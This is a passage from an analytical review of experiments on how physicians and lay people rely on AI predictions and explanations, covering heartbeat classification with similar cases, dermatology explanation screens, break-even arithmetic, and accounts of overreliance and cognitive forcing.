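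Rare classes caused more trouble. When neighbors looked nothing like what participants expected, participants struggled to see why the model had classed them as similar. None of them considered that the training data might contain too few beats of that kind. Kachuee and colleagues had evened out the classes by adding altered copies of beats, but Suresh and colleagues deliberately left them uneven to see whether the neighbor display would reveal the shortage. It didn't on its own, although participants understood the explanation when they heard it after the study.

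The researchers drew these observations from the recordings, and they almost certainly knew which screen each participant was using. They counted the people who rationalized wrong predictions on the baseline screen but gave no matching count for the neighbor screens. The quotes make the explanation plausible, but they don't measure how much less people rationalized with neighbors.

### What else could explain the difference?

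The published study, its 2021 preprint and the chapter in Suresh's thesis include no statistical tests, but the averages and standard deviations allow a rough calculation that assumes each participant's acceptance rates on the two screens are unrelated. Acceptance of wrong predictions fell by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 45 points. The drop probably isn't just chance variation between participants, though its size is very uncertain. Acceptance of correct predictions rose by 6 points, with an interval of about −9 to 21 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

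This calculation leaves out variation between beats. Each screen had its own beats, apparently the same ones for every participant, and only four beats per screen had wrong predictions. Replacing a wrong prediction that everyone accepted with one that everyone rejected would change the rate by 25 points, the entire difference between the screens. The beats on the baseline screen may have been harder. Showing each beat with neighbors to some participants and with a heat map to others would have separated the effect of the screen from that of the beats.

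The predictions also came from different sources. The baseline screen showed the network's own output, while the other two showed the result of a vote among the neighbors. The two methods may fail on different beats, and when the vote is wrong, the neighbors may be visibly divided, which makes the error easier to suspect.

No one judged the beats with only a label or without a model's help, so the comparison can't show whether the neighbors helped or the heat map and probability did harm. If physicians who saw only the label would have accepted about half the wrong predictions, the neighbors added nothing and the baseline screen made physicians' judgments worse. The rationalizing suggests the baseline might have done some harm, but people can also rationalize a label shown alone.

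"Not sure" didn't count as agreement, so the drop in agreement from 0.73 to 0.48 doesn't show how many errors physicians corrected. Participants who didn't accept a wrong prediction often asked for more information without naming another class. Extra tests take time, so how useful the neighbors are in a clinic depends on how often those tests are worthwhile. Separate counts of accepting, rejecting and unsure responses would have made that easier to judge.

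Participants also saw each beat alone. A physician would normally see a strip of several beats, recorded from several positions on the body, often over a grid for measuring distances. According to the preprint, several participants pointed this out, and the missing context sometimes left them less sure of a beat's class. Suresh and colleagues argue that the comparison between the screens still holds because the baseline had the same limitation, but the difference between the screens could shrink if physicians saw a full strip. A supraventricular beat arrives early, which is easier to see when the previous beats are shown, so physicians might catch many of the wrong predictions without neighbors.

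The neighbors may also have been unusually similar to the beat being judged. The recordings came from only 47 people, with more than 2,000 beats per person on average. Kachuee and colleagues say they tested on heartbeats that they hadn't used in training, but those beats could still have come from the same people. If Suresh and colleagues' data was split by heartbeat rather than by patient, many of a beat's nearest neighbors could be from the same patient's recording. A new hospital patient would have no earlier beats in the collection, so the closest matches might look less alike.

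The rates in the heartbeat study may not hold for unfamiliar patients, because physicians' own behavior could change as well. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared people's decisions on cases that resembled a model's training data with their decisions on unfamiliar cases that didn't. When predicting whether defendants would reoffend, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions on the unfamiliar cases. When identifying someone's profession from a short biography, they agreed with the model more often on the unfamiliar cases.

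### Did the editor add anything?

Adding the editor to the neighbors made no clear difference to how often participants agreed with the model. They accepted 50% of wrong predictions with the editor and 48% without it, and 67% of correct predictions with it and 70% without it. Because the editor always came last, practice with the neighbor display would have made it look better than it was, while fatigue could have hidden a benefit.

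Use of the editor varied with experience. Ten of the 11 physicians used it to test an idea about the model, and none of the three students did. Four physicians and two students made small changes to see whether the prediction held. Participants usually left the editor alone when the neighbors agreed and their traces looked alike, since they saw no need to check. They therefore seldom used it when all the neighbors supported a wrong label, which is when the neighbors are most dangerous.

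Five participants got results they couldn't explain or use. Typically, an edit that should have moved a beat toward an abnormal class made its neighbors more normal instead. The published paper attributes this to the model's cruder representation of rare classes, but in her thesis, Suresh says only that this may be the reason. Other possible causes are the wide beats in the "normal" class and edits that produce unrealistic beats. Participants relied on the model less after such a result, which was reasonable for classes it predicts less accurately.

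In their experiments, Liu and colleagues gave some participants interactive explanations that let them change an input and see how the prediction changed. These participants were more likely to find the model's help useful when predicting whether defendants would reoffend, but they didn't make better decisions. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more likely to fixate on characteristics such as age and race, and less likely to identify the ones that most affected the model's predictions. When they disagreed with the model, they made more mistakes.

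One possible reason is that people choose edits based on what they already believe. Someone who thinks width matters will stretch the beat, see some change in the output and take it as confirmation, without learning that the T-wave mattered more. Physicians have better grounds for their beliefs about heartbeats than most people have for their beliefs about defendants, but the participant who took narrowness as a sign of a ventricular beat shows that training doesn't remove the problem.

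Some participants in the heartbeat study said that editing had helped them understand how the model worked, but no one tested whether it had. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* describes a way to test this. Participants studied models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, then edited new reviews to make the model's original prediction less probable. With a simple model based on word counts, people who had seen the weight of each word during training lowered the probability further than people who had seen no explanation. With a more complex language model, popular highlighting methods gave no such advantage. Experimenters could give physicians a similar task, such as changing the model's prediction for a new beat from "supraventricular" to "normal" with the smallest edit they can find. Success would show that the physicians had learned something about the model. The two agreement rates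 could then show whether that knowledge helped them reject its wrong predictions.

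## Do similar cases work better than scores, heat maps or written explanations?

In the heartbeat study, physicians accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw similar beats than when they saw a probability and a heat map, but each screen showed different beats and only 14 people took part. A fairer comparison draws the cases for every screen from the same pool and changes only the explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison with 623 people who had no medical training and 153 primary care physicians. Similar cases did not clearly work better than the alternatives, though the experiment tested only one way of choosing them.

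The work appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The main results seem unchanged, since the journal figures reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match the preprint's for written explanations and for predictions shown alone. The figures below are from the preprint, which breaks the results down further.

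### Four screens for the same skin images

The lay participants had to decide whether a photograph showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a mole (nevus). They first learned the usual warning signs, such as an irregular border, and practiced with feedback. Each then judged 12 photographs from a pool of 82, half of them melanomas. The experimenters picked the photographs so that the model was right about 10 of each person's 12, close to its real accuracy.

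Each participant used one of four screens, assigned at random:

- The plain screen showed the predicted class and the model's confidence in it.
- The heat-map screen marked the regions that contributed to the prediction. It used GradCAM, a common feature attribution method for images.
- The similar-image screen showed three training images with embeddings close to that of the photograph. Two came from people with the same skin tone, light or dark, and one from someone with the other.
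- The written screen gave a few short reasons for the prediction, composed by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

All three similar images had the predicted label. In the bird experiments, choosing cases this way led people to accept most wrong labels. The comparison didn't include a display like the one for heartbeats, where similar cases can have any label.

The written reasons had a similar bias. GPT-4V received the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, with instructions to explain it using only criteria it was certain of. The explanations therefore supported the diagnosis in every case and couldn't indicate that it was doubtful. For example, when the classifier labeled an unusual but benign mole "melanoma", GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match.

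### What lay people did with right and wrong advice

Lay participants judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly on their own and 75.8% with the AI's help. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, from a first judgment without the AI to a second one with it. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Screen | Change overall | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
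|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | 62.9% |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 61.7% |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 60.9% |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61.2% |

The more a screen helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong. The written explanation has the best overall change, ahead of similar images in second place, because the AI was right five times out of six.

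To see what would happen with a better or worse AI, let $a$ be the gain when the AI is right, $b$ the loss when it is wrong, and $p$ the share of cases it gets right. Then

$$\text{net change} = p\,a - (1-p)\,b$$

and this is zero when

$$p = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

For the written explanation, that is 21.1 divided by 34.5, or about 61%. The results for the other three screens are almost the same. With any of the four screens, an AI that was right less than about 61% to 63% of the time would have made these participants worse at the task.

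The displays do differ in the sum $a + b$, which measures how much people's accuracy depended on whether the AI was right. It is 34.5 points for the written explanation, 27.9 for similar images, 24.8 for heat maps and 23.2 for the prediction alone. A larger sum means people have more to gain from an accurate AI and more to lose from an inaccurate one. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the written explanation would add 11.7 points to people's accuracy and the prediction alone would add 7.4. With an AI that was right half the time, the written explanation would lower their accuracy by about 4 points and the prediction alone by about 3.

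### Why the break-even point measures judgment

Imagine a person who can't tell good advice from bad at all. On their own, they are right in a share $u$ of cases. Whenever the AI disagrees with them, they flip a weighted coin and switch to its answer with probability $f$. There are only two possible answers here, so when the AI is right they disagree with it in a share $1-u$ of cases, and switching gains them $f(1-u)$. When the AI is wrong they disagree in a share $u$ of cases and lose $fu$. Put these into the formula for the net change, and it simplifies to

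$$\text{net change} = f\,(p - u)$$

This person breaks even when the AI is exactly as accurate as they are, no matter how often they follow it. Following it more often multiplies the gain or loss but doesn't change the break-even point. Only getting better at judging when to switch can lower that point.

Someone who flipped a coin to decide whether to follow the AI would break even at $u$, which is 69.7%. The participants broke even at about 61% to 63%, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The break-even points for the four screens were within two percentage points of one another, so the screens hardly changed how well people chose when to follow the AI, though they did change how much people followed it.

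The same arithmetic shows roughly how often people switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. With written explanations, they switched in about 44% of disagreements when the AI was right and 30% when it was wrong. The figures were 36% and 24% for similar images, 31% and 22% for heat maps, and 28% and 21% for the plain screen. Sensitivity, the $d'$ from the first section, ranged from 0.24 for the plain screen to 0.37 for written explanations. Written explanations may have a slight advantage, but chance could easily produce this difference in an experiment of this size.

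These estimates assume that, before any advice, people were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong. If the AI's mistakes were on photographs that people also found hard, people had fewer correct answers to lose. For example, if they were right about only half of the photographs the AI got wrong, the coin-flipper's break-even point would be about 65%, and the participants' own judgment would look weaker than it does above.

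In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said a wrong model hurts lay people more than a right one helps them. The table supports this, since every loss is more than one and a half times the matching gain. But much of the difference arises because people who are right 70% of the time have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The same habits would produce the opposite pattern in someone who started at 30%.

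The break-even calculation also assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same when $p$ changes. The experiment can't test this, because every lay participant saw 10 right predictions and 2 wrong ones. People shown more mistakes might notice some of them and follow the AI less, which would shrink both $a$ and $b$. They might also get better at spotting mistakes, and a less accurate model might make different, perhaps more obvious, ones. The 61% to 63% is best read as a description of how these people treated this AI, and only as a guess about how they would treat a much worse one.

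The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If switching from a correct answer to a wrong one does three times as much harm as the reverse does good, the break-even point rises to between 82% and 84% for all four screens, which is about how accurate the AI in the experiment was. Under that assumption, none of the screens noticeably helped the participants.

### Which errors the advice removed

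With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a change that isn't distinguishable from zero. So the AI reduced false alarms but didn't measurably help people recognize cancer. A false alarm usually leads to a doctor's visit, while a missed melanoma can do much more harm. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such a tool to get people with melanoma to a clinic sooner.

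Three dermatologists also rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy about 9 points more than similar images did and 11 points more than heat maps. This may be because lay people can see when a retrieved mole looks nothing like the one in the photograph, but find it harder to spot bad reasoning about a border or color when they have only just learned what to look for.

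Partly for this reason, Xu and colleagues suggest that designers of tools for the public could favor less narrative explanations, such as similar images, because people have to compare these and not just accept them. The reasoning is plausible, but the accuracy figures support it only weakly. When the AI was wrong, similar images harmed accuracy less than written explanations did, by about 3 to 4 points, but more than heat maps or the prediction alone, which did the least harm of all.

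All of these differences between individual screens are uncertain. The changes can be measured only for people who first judged the images on their own. There should be about 80 of them per screen, and each saw two wrong predictions, which gives around 160 judgments of wrong advice per screen. In the preprint's statistical models, chance could explain the differences between similar images and the plain screen, and between heat maps and the plain screen. Only the difference between the written explanation and the plain screen is statistically significant. The written explanation widened the gap between results with right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 22).

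### Physicians got a harder task

The physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses, most likely first, without a short list to choose from. Most cases were one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash), Lyme disease, and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of white blood cells that appears in the skin). The AI was right on 79% of the cases.

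Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their three diagnoses was correct in 16.1%. The table shows how many percentage points each screen added.

| Screen | First diagnosis correct | Any of the three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

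The written explanation helped lay people most and physicians least, a contrast that most of the coverage reported. Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction. That is true for their first diagnosis, but they did best with the heat map when all three diagnoses are counted. Physicians scored 8 points lower with the written explanation than with the prediction alone, but the confidence interval runs from about 21 points lower to 4 points higher. Fewer than 40 physicians saw each screen, even before dividing them by the order in which they saw the advice, so the experiment couldn't have ranked the screens unless the differences were very large.

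The physicians often failed to put the AI's correct diagnosis first. Their first diagnosis was correct in about 33% of cases with the AI's help, but would have been correct in about 79% if they had copied the AI every time. One of their three diagnoses was correct in about 60% of cases, so the right answer was second or third on the list in roughly a quarter of all cases. Many physicians presumably kept their own first choice and wrote the AI's suggestion underneath. This is heavy underreliance if only the first diagnosis counts, but in a clinic it could be a sensible way to keep a possibility open until a test result comes back.

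The gain depended on the cases the experimenters selected. They chose photographs so that the classifier would be right about 79% of the time, but in ordinary testing its average accuracy across the four main conditions was 47.8%. Physicians who used it on unselected patients would get correct advice much less often than in the experiment.

### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy. On every screen the change was about 2 points or less, compared with losses of 15 to 21 points for lay people. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their training and resisted the AI's errors. (A supplementary table has a figure of −34.9 points for wrong advice, but that is the gap between the results with right and wrong advice, and not a fall in accuracy.)

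The conclusion may be true, but the physicians' low starting accuracy makes it hard to establish. Wrong advice lowers accuracy only by replacing a correct answer, and the physicians had few of those. If they were right in 11.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, their accuracy on those cases could have fallen by at most 11.5 points. About 76 physicians judged the cases before seeing the AI's advice, and each saw two or three wrong predictions. Together they would have had around 20 correct first diagnoses to give up, or about five for each screen, which is too few to show much about resistance to persuasion.

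As a share of correct answers, the two groups' losses don't look so different. A fall of 2 points would be about 18% of the physicians' correct answers. Lay people who saw only the prediction lost 14.6 points out of 69.7, or about 21%, and those who read a written explanation lost about 30%.

The second problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that the preprint compares accuracy, which doesn't always change when a physician accepts a wrong prediction. When there are only two possible answers, a person who goes from right to wrong must have adopted the AI's mistake. But with hundreds of possible diagnoses, a physician can also replace her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, and her accuracy stays the same. Detecting this requires knowing how often physicians wrote down the AI's wrong diagnosis. That rate matters most for judging single predictions, and it should be possible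 to calculate from the answers they typed.

### What the medical students add

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. They counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. The share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13), and 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

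This comparison is fairer than the one with lay people, because everyone had the same cases and the same answer format. But the definition of "deferential" can include people who are simply bad at the task. For example, a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right about 11.5% of cases would have a 78% chance of being wrong about both of two cases that the AI got wrong. She would then count as deferential if her correct answers were on other cases. If the students were less accurate on their own, as one would expect, more of them would meet the definition even if they followed the AI no more than physicians did.

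Deferential people were also less accurate to begin with. Among lay people, their accuracy was 65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues infer that those who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That could well be right, and it would matter a great deal for design, but the same objection applies, because the way the researchers sorted people would produce some of this difference by itself.

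In the preprint's estimates, physicians' deference did not fall steadily with clinical experience. Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 16 points lower for those with 10 to 20 years, but only 4 points lower for those with 5 to 10 years and 3 points lower for those with more than 20. The last two differences could easily be chance. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia DBMI, the university department where Xu works, nevertheless describes physicians' resilience as rising directly with experience.

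Written explanations did appear to help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when physicians had no AI. DHInsights takes this to mean that they had a better sense of when to be confident. However, the reported significance level fits a correlation over about 26 data points, which suggests one point per physician. If so, the result shows that more accurate physicians tended to be more confident, but not that any of them knew which of her own 12 diagnoses to doubt, which is what someone judging a single prediction needs to know.

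### Seeing the AI's answer first

Four of the experiment's eight groups saw the AI's advice alongside each image when they first answered. The experimenters then hid the advice and asked for a second answer. The other four groups answered first without the advice, then saw it and answered again. By the end, everyone had seen the same information about each image.

Lay people who judged first ended up 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI's output first, while physicians who judged first ended up 2 points less accurate. Neither difference was significant.

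The case for judging first therefore rests on the deferential share. Among lay people, it was 7 to 10 points higher on each screen when they saw the AI first. Among physicians, the estimates ranged from no difference on the plain screen to 12 points higher with written explanations. Most of these differences are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant on its own. Columbia DBMI describes clinicians who saw the AI first as noticeably more likely to defer to it, and the preprint calls its finding clear evidence for letting people judge first. Both claims are stronger than the preprint's tables support, since the tables show a consistent hint of an effect in lay people and a very uncertain one in physicians.

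### Other experiments with clinicians

Explanations have helped specialists in at least one experiment on the same disease. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compared the diagnoses of 76 dermatologists when they saw only an AI's prediction and when they also saw explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanations. The gain of 2.8 points is small but probably not due to chance. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

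An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. They fixed their gaze more often on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. One would hope for more effort during disagreements, when a second look is most useful. As with the lay results, however, the gain could come just from following a more accurate AI more often. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), an earlier experiment by Chanda and colleagues, makes this plausible because it found that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence.

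Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats of explanation from language models in radiology and found that setting out the model's reasoning helped physicians' diagnoses. Written reasons helped physicians least in the dermatology experiment, but the text there was a few bullet points defending a label that another model had already fixed, written under instructions to leave out anything uncertain. An explanation that goes through the findings is more useful to a physician because she can see where the argument goes wrong. The term "written explanation" covers both kinds of text, much as "similar cases" covers both a mixed set of neighbors and three images with the same label.

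Prototypes have done less well with clinicians. In *The Human Factor in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicolson and colleagues asked sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Seeing the model's predictions made their estimates much more accurate. Adding explanations based on prototype images did not clearly improve accuracy further on average, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than with the predictions alone.

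### Earlier comparisons of examples with scores and heat maps

Older experiments conflict more clearly on whether similar cases help. Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, tested several forms of AI support on clinicians with different levels of experience. A list of probabilities for the possible diagnoses helped them more than similar images did. The least experienced clinicians gained most from good advice, but faulty advice misled clinicians at every level, including experts. This is a reason to be cautious about the primary care physicians' apparent immunity to faulty advice. Clinicians who diagnose skin cancer well on their own have correct answers that faulty advice can change, and it changed some of them in this experiment.

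Similar cases have worked at least as well as heat maps. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to judge an image classifier's labels for everyday photographs and dog breeds. Heat maps were no more effective than the nearest training images. On the dogs, which are harder to tell apart, people using heat maps did worse than the classifier alone.

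*Visual Correspondence-Based Explanations Improve AI Robustness and Human-AI Team Accuracy* (Taesiri, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2022) describes classifiers that compare patches of the input with patches of training images and show people which patches matched. These displays helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than plain nearest neighbors did. The people and the classifier together were also more accurate than either alone, which is rare in experiments of this kind.

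In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen and colleagues (2023) had people think aloud while they made predictions with an AI's help, using either feature-based or example-based explanations. The feature-based explanations didn't improve people's decisions and made them rely too much on the AI. People did better with examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that people override an AI when their own intuition about the likely answer, which features matter, or what the AI can't do gives them a reason to. Examples seem to have given people more information on which to base these intuitions.

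### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how accurate the AI was compared with the people. The most persuasive screen performs best when the AI is more accurate than the people, but it can perform worst when the experimenters show wrong predictions in half the trials. This follows from the formula $f(p-u)$, which applies to any task with two answers. It could explain why written reasons looked best for lay people in dermatology, where the AI was right 83% of the time and the participants 70%.

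The usefulness of similar cases also depends on the task, because they help only people who can see the relevant similarity. Most people can tell whether two dogs have the same ears, but someone who has just learned about irregular borders can't reliably tell whether two moles are alike in the ways that distinguish melanoma, and may be swayed by color or size. To that person, similar cases just look like more support for the AI's answer. This fits the pattern that examples worked better than heat maps for dogs and everyday objects but gave lay people no clear advantage for moles.

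Expertise should help for the same reason. In Zewe's account, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. If that is right, similar cases ought to be more useful to physicians, who can check whether a retrieved image matches. The physicians in the heartbeat study did reason this way, comparing waves and intervals in clinical terms. The primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment were less able to check, because they recognized so few of the conditions unaided. They were close to beginners at this task despite their medical expertise, so we can't assume that a physician is able to judge a given set of similar cases.

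The choice of cases may matter most. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, showing lay people three images that all supported the prediction made them follow it somewhat more, whether or not it was right. The experiment didn't test a screen with cases from both classes, like the one that helped people reject wrong bird labels, so we don't know whether lay people would have caught more of the AI's mistakes with such a screen. Clinicians in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment did best with a list of probabilities, which also draws attention to the alternatives.

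## Why do people accept wrong predictions despite an explanation, and what reduces it?

In the dermatology experiment, written reasons made lay people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers have offered four main accounts of why explanations do so little to stop people accepting wrong predictions. More than one may be true, but they suggest different remedies.

| Account | Why people accept a wrong prediction | What should reduce it |
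|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any explanation makes a prediction seem well founded | Removing the explanation or making it less convincing |
| Anchoring | They see the model's answer first and don't move far enough from it | Answering before seeing the prediction |
| Effort | Checking seems to cost more than it is worth | Making checks easier or right answers more valuable |
| Verifiability | Nothing on the screen lets them find out whether the prediction is right | Showing something they can check the answer against |

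### Does any explanation persuade?

If people accept a prediction because its explanation sounds convincing, a more persuasive explanation should increase acceptance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants read a short table of facts about someone and decided whether that person would pass a school course or earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters also read an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

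People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The persuasive style seemed to have a similar effect, but the increase was not statistically significant. The effect weakened with the extreme style, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. Having an explanation at all therefore seems to matter more than how forcefully it argues.

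Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups, even though the AI was right more often than not. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people per style could easily miss. Accuracy would stay the same only if acceptance of wrong predictions rose 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones, but they hadn't planned that analysis, so the finding needs confirming.

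### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check a prediction by weighing the effort against the likely benefit. A simple version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose a share $e$ of predictions is wrong, a check catches a share $d$ of those, catching one is worth $V$, and a check costs $c$. Then checking is worthwhile when

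$$e\,d\,V > c$$

If one prediction in five is wrong and checking catches half of the errors, a physician finds one error in every ten predictions she checks. The heartbeat model was wrong about 1.7% of the time, so at the same catch rate she would find about one error in every 118 predictions. People have less reason to check any single prediction when a model is more accurate, even though each remaining error may do just as much harm.

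Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, as in many earlier experiments. On harder mazes, where working alone took much more effort, the explanation reduced overreliance. It also helped more when it was easier to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

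This could explain why so many other explanations failed. Someone who wants to check an AI's answer about a passage of text has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. An AI that estimates the calories in a meal may list the ingredients, but adding up their calories is about as hard as guessing the total. In both cases the explanation saves little effort, so people either do the whole task themselves or accept the prediction.

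The maze results suggest that overreliance is not simply a fixed human weakness. But mazes are unusual because anyone who makes the effort can solve them, while a physician who spends another minute on an ambiguous heartbeat may still not know what it is.

### Can the explanation settle the question?

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone only to the extent that people can use them to check the AI's answer. For example, if an AI says a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check whether the path crosses a wall. Most explanations of predictions don't allow such a check. Highlighted words and lists of important factors describe how the model reached its answer, but even an accurate description doesn't make a wrong answer easier to reject.

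The paper sorts 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the prediction. In all five where it did, people using the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three, including Taesiri and colleagues' experiment with matching image patches, they did, but they also did when shown only the prediction and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but the people who proposed the theory sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were known. It would be more convincing if others had sorted them without knowing the results.

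The effort and verifiability accounts have the same implications for mazes, but different ones for questions such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Paying people more might make them study the list of factors longer, but if the list has little bearing on the answer, extra study won't help them separate right predictions from wrong ones and may just make them doubt both more.

Showing similar heartbeats, a nearest-neighbor explanation, lets people partly check a prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* lists nearest neighbors among the explanations that don't allow verification, but it also describes verification as a matter of degree. Even a path drawn through a maze allows only a partial check. If the path runs through a wall, the AI's reason is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out.

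### Answering before seeing the prediction

If people accept wrong predictions because they anchor on them, hiding the prediction until the user has answered may help. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgments so that people think more carefully. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that require an alternative diagnosis before they accept the first.

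*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such interruptions reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing only an explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people in the same experiment also accepted fewer correct predictions. One would expect this if the interruptions made people think harder without giving them better evidence. The benefit went mostly to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy demanding thought.

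In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), clinicians gave their own answers one to two weeks before seeing the AI's. The 32 throat specialists and trainees first chose among seven categories for patients, most of them hoarse, using voice recordings and basic patient information. They then saw the same cases again, with their earlier answer and a card showing the AI's category, a short reason, and how consistently the model had chosen that category across the patient's recordings.

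Clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% after they saw the AI's answers. It rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. In 102 assessments, the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer in 24 of them (23.5%). Clinicians changed only 5.1% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them, so second thoughts alone probably don't explain the switches.

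Anchoring can't fully explain why these clinicians gave up correct answers for wrong ones, because they first judged each case before seeing the AI's answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its category 39% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. That corresponds to a sensitivity $d'$ of 0.24, the same as for lay people in the dermatology experiment who saw only a prediction and its confidence, though the tasks are very different. Answering first evidently didn't make these specialists good at telling when to switch.

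Answering first may still have made the clinicians switch less often, but everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show how many wrong answers they would have accepted if they had seen the card from the start. Keeping one's own answer can also mean rejecting a correct prediction. The model alone was right in 71.4% of these cases, well above the clinicians' accuracy after they had seen the card.

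The AI did help with the most serious cases, though. Clinicians recognized 75% of the precancerous and malignant lesions after seeing the card, up from 54% before, and raised only slightly more false alarms.

### Showing reference cases for the predicted diagnosis

Someone who has formed an opinion still needs a way to test it against the model's. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, let physicians compare a chest X-ray with four others that physicians had confirmed as examples of the AI's diagnosis. The name "2-factor" refers to two requirements. The system has to retrieve suitable images, and the physician has to recognize the same disease in the new X-ray. If the new X-ray doesn't look like the four examples, the physician has a reason to reject the diagnosis.

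The researchers tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three on each of four screens, by choosing from 14 options. The AI was right in two thirds of the cases. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Screen | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
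| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four reference images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The reference images may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, but there is no sign that they helped anyone catch wrong ones. Even the five-point gain on correct diagnoses is within the margin of error. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 70% with reference images, but this figure matches only the accuracy on cases where the AI was right.

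Wrong AI diagnoses didn't lower physicians' accuracy on any screen, which Solomon and colleagues take as a sign that physicians relied on their own expertise instead. As in the dermatology experiment, accuracy is a poor measure of this, because many physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have been wrong anyway. The researchers recorded how often each physician gave the AI's diagnosis. Reporting that rate separately for right and wrong AI diagnoses would show how often physicians accepted the wrong ones.

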